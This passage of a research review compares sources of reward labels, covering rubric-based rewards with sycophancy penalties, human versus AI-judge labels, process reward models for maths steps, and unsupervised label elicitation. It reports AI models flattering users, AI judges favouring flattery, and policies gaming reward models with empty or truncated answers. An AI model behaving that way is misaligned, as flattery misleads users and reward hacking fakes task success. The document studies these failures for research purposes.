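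r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w₈₉φ₈₉(x, y)

Here φᵢ is the score on item i and wᵢ is that item's weight. A developer can read the weights to see why one answer scores higher than another, which an ordinary reward model doesn't show.

The researchers estimated the weights from rankings by three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model received the full constitution and several responses to a prompt. It picked the response that best fitted the constitution, then the best of those remaining, and so on. The researchers fitted a separate reward model to each model's roughly 800 rankings, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It assumes that the chance of picking response y next is

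exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), summed over the responses y′ that remain

Sycophancy is hard to score from a single response, because praise may be deserved. For this item, the grader obtained a fresh answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and compared the two. A response counted as sycophantic if its substance had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. If it had moved the other way, it counted as "performative independence", a separate item. In the test prompts, users asked for feedback on a poem or a mathematical solution and said they liked or disliked it.

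The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, although all three models had ranked responses under the same constitution. If the weight were 0.2, a response that moved three levels towards the user's opinion would gain 0.6 points and, with all other scores equal, would win 65% of comparisons.

The sign of one weight among 89 doesn't prove that Gemma favours sycophancy itself. Some of the items overlap, and Gemma also graded the responses it ranked, so its grading errors could have affected the weights. But a policy trained on this reward would still score higher for sycophancy, which is what matters to a developer.

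### Penalties and sign constraints

Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty for both sycophancy and performative independence. They then selected the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed pool and fine-tuned the model on them. They compared the ratings the model gave the same text when the user liked it and when the user disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the gap between these ratings for all three models, including on written arguments, which were not used in training. With strong penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models they compared. It didn't disappear, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

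This repair requires knowing which weight is wrong. A more general repair is to constrain the signs of the weights when fitting them, so that desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings then determine how much each behaviour matters but can't change the sign of its weight. The researchers exempted only two items, on arguing for liberal and conservative positions.

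Gaebler and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with the constrained reward, where larger penalties again reduced the gap. The measured improvement therefore comes from adding a penalty to the constrained reward. The constraint alone guarantees only that the reward has no positive weight on sycophancy, and a weight of zero would not discourage sycophancy the policy already shows. The constraint seems to do little harm, since on prompts that set helpfulness against safety, the constrained reward agreed with established reward models almost as closely as the unconstrained one did.

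The rubric may also block some errors without any constraint. The researchers altered a growing share of preference labels to favour stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policies, which also became more stereotyped when recommending films. Policies trained with the rubric barely changed. One of its items records whether a response treats people differently by gender but not which gender benefits, so no weight on that item can express the stereotype. However, the comparison somewhat favours the rubric, because its weights also depended on about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, while the ordinary reward models were fine-tuned only on job recommendations. Every policy also learned from a fixed pool of responses, so the experiments don't show how well the rubric would withstand reinforcement learning.

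### Agreement in human labels

Human labels can reward sycophancy too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such labels makes it worse. Suppose that a user states a false belief and that a share p of the starting policy's answers agree with it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and M₀ the average over the correcting ones, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. After ideal training, the share of agreeing answers is

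pM₁ / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If training is gentle, this amounts to agreeing answers having a higher average reward than correcting ones. Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. If β is 0.1 and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correcting one, a policy that starts with 30% agreeing answers ends with 76%. If only 1% agree at the start, the share rises to just 7%, so a policy that already gives correcting answers almost every time has some protection.

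The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from comparisons that pair one with the other. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, this difference depends on the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over those pairs, where P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. The reward can therefore favour correction even when labellers prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

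Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

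Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts β log(M₁/M₀) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that quantity is positive, which comes to 0.2 points in the example above. They didn't test the correction in training, but Gaebler and colleagues used a sycophancy penalty of similar form.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether three sets of human labels favored agreement with the user. A judge graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In tests, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched human verdicts about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often labelers preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

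| Type of claim in Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Anthropic dialogue | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims, where agreeing is the right response. More worryingly, the preference was 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which recruited labellers from five countries to study differences in values, people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. The error in human labels seems to depend on who labels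 the answers and what they are asked to judge. But even if labels favoured agreement only with valid claims, a reward model trained on them could learn the simpler rule that agreement is good.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the difference between datasets could arise if people who label answers to their own questions share the misconception in the question, and so prefer the answer that repeats it. They conjecture that independent labellers would produce less sycophantic reward models.

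### Whether AI labels add the error or copy it

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for AI feedback and explicit rules, which could avoid the biases of human labellers. But their mathematics applies to any labeller, and a direct comparison suggests that AI judges can favour flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions that expressed an opinion and used GPT-4o to write a flattering and a plainer answer to each. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Reward models trained on a public collection of preferences chose it about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on roughly 40% of the pairs.

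These judges are now old, and 100 questions is a small sample. But the gap is large and appeared on identical pairs, so the judges can't simply have been reproducing these people's preferences.

Written instructions can introduce the error too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. In the rubric for social harmony, Claude instructed the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on a judge's grades. They used 20 values with two rubrics each, one that emphasised the value and one that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for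 a neutral judge. The gap grew steadily during training. However, the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause this problem. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

Preference labels of either kind may account for only a modest part of the sycophancy in finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three forms of sycophancy at each training stage of three small open models. Preference training increased it in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. One of the models was Tülu 3, whose standard recipe uses GPT-4o's labels. Preference training made it agree with users' opinions 7.2 points more often, but also made it less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.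 Yang and colleagues caution that much of the earlier fine-tuning data came from larger models that had been through preference training, so preference labels may have had some of their effect through that data.

The same study gives a reason to think AI labels also copy the error from people. Before any fine-tuning, all three models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. They had presumably learned this from human writing, and a judge built on such a model could show the same bias in its labels. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the answers models give, not which answers they prefer.

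AI labels therefore probably do both, but the evidence is stronger that they add to the error. How much they add depends heavily on the judge. Under the same constitution, Gemma's rankings produced a reward for sycophancy, while GPT-OSS's produced a penalty. Developers can therefore avoid some of the error by testing judges on pairs of responses that differ only in how much they agree with a user's false claim.

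## Human, judge and sampled labels for steps of mathematical reasoning

Mathematics is a good subject for comparing label sources because a step in a solution is usually either right or wrong, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is too flattering. It also allows a third source of labels besides people and judges. When a problem has a known answer, a program can test a step by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach that answer.

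The reward models in the earlier cases give one score to a whole answer, while a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Language models often reach the right final answer through a faulty step, and a reward based only on the final answer reinforces the faulty step too. Developers can use the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or combine them, for example by multiplying them, into one score per solution for best-of-n selection.

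### Three ways to label a step

A person can read a solution and mark each step, as labellers did for PRM800K, a large public dataset from OpenAI. A language model prompted to act as a judge can do the same. Sampling, also called Monte Carlo estimation, labels a step by having a model continue the solution from there several times and counting how many continuations reach the known answer.

Suppose 3 of 8 continuations succeed. The soft label is the share of successes, 3/8 = 0.375. The "any success" label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. Training moves the reward model's score for the step towards the label, as with the soft labels in Google's study.

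Both labels depend on how likely the sampling model is to succeed from that point, which is different from whether the step is correct. If the chance of success is q, the "any success" label with eight continuations is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. A wrong step from which the model recovers 20% of the time gets a label of 1 in 83% of cases. A right step in a problem so hard that the model can finish it only 5% of the time gets a label of 0 in 66% of cases. With 32 continuations, the right step would get a 0 only 19% of the time, but the wrong step would almost always get a 1.

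*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each error from a reward model trained on sampled labels. The model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10.

The researchers also compared sampled labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K. They used seven models to write the continuations, and the labels agreed only 61% to 67% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter model did no better than one with 1.5 billion. Human errors explain some of the disagreement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automated rewards, cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. If that estimate is right, and errors in the human and sampled labels are independent,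 65% agreement would mean that sampled labels are right about 75% of the time.

### The Qwen team's comparison

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, directly compares the three sources of labels. The team had trained process reward models on sampled labels and found them much worse at locating errors than one trained on PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset. To find out why, they labelled the same 860,000 solutions both by sampling eight continuations per step and by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge each step. They trained reward models on each set of labels, on 264,000 samples from PRM800K, and on 440,000 from Math-Shepherd, an older public dataset with sampled labels. Every reward model started from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

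Their main test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The problems come from four datasets, from the school exercises of GSM8K to the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. A reward model has to find the first wrong step or pass the solution as correct. If a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

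F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A reward model that passes everything therefore scores zero. In the other test, best-of-8, the reward model chooses one of eight solutions, and only that solution's final answer is checked. The table gives F1 scores for ProcessBench and, in the last column, the average percentage of right answers in best-of-8 across seven benchmarks.

| Labels in Zhang and colleagues | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
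|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampled (Qwen) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best average F1 with the least data, while sampled labels gave the worst, even with more than three times as much data. But the human labels were for a different set of solutions, so only the comparison between judge and sampled labels isolates the effect of the labels.

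The results by dataset fit the explanation that sampled labels depend on the sampling model's ability. Qwen's sampled labels did best of all on GSM8K, where Qwen can finish nearly every problem. On OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on these labels passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the one trained on judge labels. The model trained on sampled labels had probably learned to treat steps in hard problems as wrong.

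### Why best-of-8 gives a different ranking

On best-of-8, the ranking of the reward models trained on Qwen's own sampled labels, the judge labels and the human labels is reversed. The differences are small, and no reward model beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. But there are good reasons why a reward model that is better at finding errors might do no better on this test.

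If only one of eight solutions reaches the right answer, and it does so through a faulty step, a reward model that detects the fault will reject the solution and lose the point, while one that misses the fault can win it. Zhang and colleagues checked right-answer solutions by hand and found that faulty steps were more common on harder problems. ProcessBench contains 521 flawed solutions with right answers. The reward model trained on human labels detected 38.2% of these, averaged over the four datasets, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd detected 3.8%.

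Sampled labels are also closer to what best-of-8 measures, since both concern the chance of a right final answer. Several public process reward models seem to have shifted towards judging only whether the final answer is right. Four of them gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The method of combining the step scores also matters. If each score is the chance that a step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. But scores learned from sampled labels all estimate the chance of the same event, reaching the right answer. A solution with step scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 gets a product of 0.30, although the last score suggests that the answer is right. The Qwen researchers found that using only the last score worked better for sampled labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for human and judge labels.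 The table uses the product for all three kinds of label, so it may understate how well sampled labels can do on best-of-8.

### Keeping the labels on which judge and sampling agree

The Qwen team's remedy was agreement filtering, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the sampling method place the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the sampled labels. The three models differed little on best-of-8.

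Keeping only the solutions on which the two methods agree helps because they make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose each method finds the right location 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and wrong guesses are spread evenly over five other locations. They will agree on the right location 36% of the time and on the same wrong one 3.2% of the time. The filter would keep 39% of the solutions, and 92% of those would have the right label. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because both methods can misplace the same subtle error, and the filter keeps any mistake they share.

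Soft and "any success" labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but "any success" labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that survived filtering. One reason is that soft labels give many correct steps less than full marks because the problem is hard. The researchers also tried requiring more successes before marking a step as correct, and each increase made the results worse. This suggests that marking correct steps as wrong does more harm than marking some wrong steps as correct. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* finds that positive labels based on few successful continuations, which the "any success" rule accepts, are the least reliable, so it may be better to leave such steps out than to mark them wrong.

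The team trained its released 7-billion-parameter reward model on the filtered data. The model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, finally beating the majority vote. The 72-billion-parameter judge scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly. The smaller model did better partly because the sampled labels added information from the known answers.

### Repairing sampled labels

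Later work has tried to correct sampled labels without such a large judge. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) first measured how often the sampling model could solve each question from scratch. On questions the model rarely solved, its labels tended to place the first error too early. On questions a strong model usually solved, its labels tended to place the first error too late, because the model could repair the error. The labelling mistakes therefore vary systematically with the difficulty of the question and the strength of the sampling model.

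The researchers concentrated on questions the sampler could usually solve and adjusted the labels for its ability. If c is the share of successful continuations from a step and s is the model's success rate on the whole question, the adjusted label is

min(c / s, 1)

A step with 3 successes in 8 attempts gets a label of 0.75 if the model normally solves the question half the time, and 1 if it normally does so 37.5% of the time. They used these labels for the steps shortly before a suspected error and kept "any success" labels elsewhere.

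With 197,000 samples, their reward model scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The lead came from the easier problems. The PRM800K model scored higher on OlympiadBench, 50.7 to 45.9, and the two were level on Omni-MATH.

Xie and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge to deal with recovery. It read the successful continuations and discounted any that had explicitly corrected the step being labelled, which raised the average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The researchers then repeatedly retrained the reward model, replacing labels that differed sharply from its scores, and the average F1 rose to 57.4. This stage relies on the model's scores being correct more often than the labels they replace, which is more plausible after the judge has removed the worst errors.

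Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) avoids continuations by measuring how much each step raises the model's probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. This reduces the computation needed for labelling by more than 80%.

### Training without step labels

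A reward model can learn to find faulty steps from labels that only mark whole solutions as correct or incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains one by assuming that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. Its reward model scored 64.3 on ProcessBench. The score fell only to 62.0 when the researchers corrupted 20% of the correct solutions in the training data to imitate right answers with faulty reasoning.

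Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a 4-billion-parameter model reason about a solution, mark each step, and then give a verdict on the whole. They rewarded only the final verdict. Checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, so training improved the checking too. Training on only 3,200 labelled solutions raised the model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, above the 79.4 of GPT-5.4-Instruct. In a test on a related model, removing the written reasoning cut the gain in F1 from 13.9 points to 0.7. The method also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept improving at whole-solution verdicts while its step marks got worse, perhaps because it had learned a shortcut.

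Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, removed the known answers too. They place a plus sign after each step that they suppose correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then read off the probabilities that a language model gives to those signs. If pₜ is the probability of a plus after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log(1 − pⱼ) + log p₁ + … + log pⱼ₋₁

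Suppose the probabilities of a plus after steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The chance that the first error is at step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.50, compared with 0.10 for step 1, 0.18 for step 2 and 0.22 for no error.

The method scores about 13 solutions together, with the marks on earlier solutions serving as examples for later ones. Reinforcement learning trains a reward model to propose error positions that raise this joint score. The score had its own systematic error, because it could become very high when every solution had the same mark, such as "no error". The researchers added a penalty for batches in which more than about three quarters of the marks were at either extreme.

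Their reward model used the solutions in PRM800K without the labels. It averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, above the 37 of the same language model judging solutions one at a time but well below the 73.5 of Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter model. On best-of-8, though, it chose the right answer 60.1% of the time, about as often as eight supervised reward models from other projects (60.0% to 60.8%) and a supervised version that the researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels (60.0%).

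### Accurate labels and useful rewards

The same mismatch between measures appears in other work. Training raised the ProcessBench score of Fan and colleagues' model by 25 points but its best-of-8 result by only half a point, from 72.8% to 73.3%. Xie and colleagues found that discounting self-corrections raised the labels' agreement with people only from 66.5% to 69.3%, yet raised the resulting reward model's F1 by 14 points. This is likely because discounting them removed a systematic error that the reward model would otherwise have learned.

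The clearest evidence against choosing labels by accuracy alone comes from reinforcement learning. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies with their unsupervised reward model and with the supervised version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates when trained with the supervised version, but completed all 532 updates with the unsupervised one without visibly exploiting the reward model. On all three benchmarks, the policy trained with the unsupervised model slightly outperformed one rewarded for correct final answers.

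A third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, exploited both reward models. With the supervised one, it began to produce empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 updates. With the unsupervised one, it learned after about 100 updates to write one correct opening step and stop. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it set out the two possible cases without solving them and received a reward of 0.99.

To find the cause, the researchers trained another reward model with the ordinary supervised method on labels from the unsupervised model. With this reward model, the policy put its whole solution into a single long step instead of giving empty answers. The type of exploitation therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method, although this test used only one policy. The test also shows that human labels can leave a reward model with a worse weakness than automated labels do,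 even when people are better at locating errors.

Accuracy still matters to some extent. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. But they conclude that accuracy only roughly predicts training results, and that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more. In another study they review, using a process reward model as the reward cut a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%. Consulting it only when every attempt at a question had failed avoided the problem. Developers who plan to use step scores in reinforcement learning can therefore compare label sources better with a short training run checked against known answers than with ProcessBench alone.

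## A reward model trained on the model's own labels

The unsupervised reward model of Gadetsky and colleagues learned to find faulty steps from a language model's own probabilities. A year earlier, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a similar idea on several tasks, including the comparisons used to train a chat assistant. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses no human labels or stronger judge. It searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, wanted a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably.

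### Scoring a set of labels

ICM turns every task into claims that are true or false. For a preference comparison, one claim is that answer A is better and another is that answer B is better. The first part of the score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label when its prompt contains all the other claims with their labels:

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

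Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions. Two solutions to the same problem with different final answers can't both be correct, for example, and A and B can't each be better than the other. The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

The table scores four ways of labelling five claims: 6 × 7 = 42, 6 × 7 = 48, 15 + 8 = 23, 15 + 8 = 21 and 9 × 5 = 45. The probabilities are made up, and α = 1. Each contradictory pair lowers the score by two points because the formula counts it once for each claim in the pair.

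| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | Contradictory pairs | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.26 | 2 | −4.26 |
| False, true, false, true, false | 0.70 | −1.78 | 0 | −1.78 |
| True, false, false, true, true | 0.50 | −3.47 | 0 | −3.47 |

Labeling everything "true" gives the most predictable labels, because after four "true" labels a model assigns a high probability to a fifth, and only the contradictions rule this labeling out. The third row reverses every correct label without contradicting itself, so checking for contradictions can't distinguish it from the first row. It scores lower than the first row only because the model already associates "true" with correct arithmetic.

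### Searching for the labels

The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so ICM can't check them all. It searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest. It favours unlabelled claims that have a logical connection to labelled ones, but it can also return to a claim and revise its label.
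3. If two labels contradict each other, it tries every consistent pair of labels for those claims and adopts the best pair if this raises the score.
4. It keeps the result if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the result with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly, so the search becomes less likely to accept a change that lowers the score. If a change lowers the score by 5, the chance of accepting it is 61% at the start and 2% after 1,000 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

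The repair in step 3 matters because α is usually 50, so a contradiction lowers the score no more than a 0.04 drop in P(D) does. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in place. After the search ends, they fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

### Results on four tasks

The researchers tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The task in GSM8K verification is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, and in TruthfulQA, whether an answer repeats a common misconception. They compared ICM with training on gold labels (the benchmark's own answers) for these two tasks, and with training on crowdsourced preferences for Alpaca, a set of paired replies to user requests. They also trained on labels from GPT-4o, which voted ten times on each item. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

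| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 78.1 (gold) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (gold) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca preferences | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (gold) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels and did slightly better than crowdsourced ones. One person labeled each Alpaca training pair, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. The model's own labels were therefore a better guide to the majority vote than one crowdworker's labels.

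In the fourth task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Wen and colleagues chose it to study an ability that models have and people mostly lack. Five recruited annotators reached about 60% on 100 test pairs, compared with about 80% for ICM. The human sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The model's errors also did less harm than random ones. The model did worse on the test when the examples in its prompt had randomly placed label errors than when they had ICM's labels, although both sets of labels were equally accurate. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's understanding of the task.

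### Training an assistant without outside labels

For a larger test, Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku and ignored the human labels. They used ICM with the older Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 of them. They trained an initial reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the whole set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on Anthropic's production human labels. A policy trained with the final model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model, though the judge was another Anthropic reward model, not people.

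This advantage disappeared when the researchers moved to Claude 4 Sonnet, a much stronger model, for the paper's January 2026 revision. The assistant trained without outside labels matched the one trained on production human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

The revision also includes a version of ICM for long conversations, which would not all fit into one prompt. It splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the part left out. Where labels conflict, it keeps the most confident one and sets the others to agree with it. After relabeling every part, it retrains the model on the new labels and starts another round.

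With 5,000 comparisons and Claude 4 Sonnet, this method produced a reward model that scored 79% on RewardBench, lower than the score of the one trained on human labels. The human labels helped especially on two difficult subsets, one of chat and one of mathematics. Most of the reward models were close to chance on these, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Training on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons still beat training on 512 human-labelled ones, by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels, the model's own labels may well be the better choice.

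The first test is weak evidence about exploitation. Both policies trained for only 20,000 episodes, and the public Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of comparisons with the human-label policy, so neither was close to a finished assistant. People still chose the conversations and wrote the question that defined the task, "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?" *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that ICM gives limited control over the resulting model and still needs a human-written task description or constitution.

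### Simpler methods and a failed replication

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code, though they confirmed with the original researchers that they had used the same settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 claims. On the gender task, it rose to about 65%, then fell to 60%. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would have helped, but a developer without trusted labels can't tell when accuracy peaks.

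ICM is also slow. Every step scores all the labelled claims again, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end GPUs.

Shrivastava and colleagues found that bootstrapping, a much cheaper method, works nearly as well. The model labels some claims, uses those labels as examples when it labels others, and repeats. They added a consistency rule that resolves contradictions in favour of the claim the model is most confident about. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on gold labels. Even a prompt with randomly labelled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap to a prompt with gold-labelled examples, probably because the examples show the model what the task is.

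These benchmarks are therefore fairly easy to do well on. Some of ICM's apparent gain may also come from a poor baseline, since the original prompts ended in a stray space that seems to have lowered the untrained model's accuracy. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the untrained model instead of the reported 65%, which leaves much less room for ICM to improve on it.

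TruthfulQA has a more serious problem, because its consistency rule uses the gold labels. The model must give the same label to answers that share a gold label. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, the gold labels mark London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong. If the model recognises one of these as wrong, the rule requires it to label the other three as wrong too. The TruthfulQA result is therefore not fully unsupervised.

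Researchers disagree about which part of the score matters. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability, although without the consistency rule, the search on Alpaca nearly always gave every claim the same label. Fabien Roger of Anthropic, who worked on the replication, wrote in the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that follow-up work had left him "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". The two views are closer than they seem because bootstrapping also chooses labels that fit earlier ones. It therefore tends to increase mutual predictability without calculating it, and the compute-heavy search seems unnecessary.

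The model's own labels may not keep matching gold labels as the dataset grows. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, results with gold labels improved by roughly 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing and some collapsed to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that a large set of gold labels can teach the model something new, while its own labels mainly bring out what it already knows. They did not test ICM at this size, but the same explanation would apply to it.

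### Why coherent labels are often right

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of its joint probability, adding one label at a time:

log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

A set of labels with a high joint probability has a short description under the model. For example, a probability of 1 in 1,024 corresponds to 10 bits. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid fitting noise. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods of this kind, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from the model that most closely approximates the process behind the true labels. They argue that this is a pretrained model for language tasks. But if the model approximates the process badly, coherence does little to ensure that the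 labels are accurate.

ICM's score differs from this definition because it conditions each label on all the others, so labels can support one another circularly. Suppose a model gives two related claims an 89% chance of both being false, a 9% chance of both being true, and a 1% chance for each mixed case. The joint probability of "both false" is about ten times that of "both true". But if either claim is true, the other is true 90% of the time. Mutual predictability is therefore −0.21 for "both true" and −0.02 for "both false", a very small difference.

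### When all the labels share an error

ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the task. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing in the task description suggested this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

The danger is greater when the model can recognise a different concept more easily than the intended one. If it can predict a statement's political leaning more reliably than its truth, labels that follow political leaning may score higher than labels that follow truth. Those labels could all be consistent with one another, which would make them look correct.

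In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods for this danger. They used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM because it takes less compute, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM. In one test, they took pairs of mathematical solutions and added a character who agreed with one solution at random, which lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less salient to the model.

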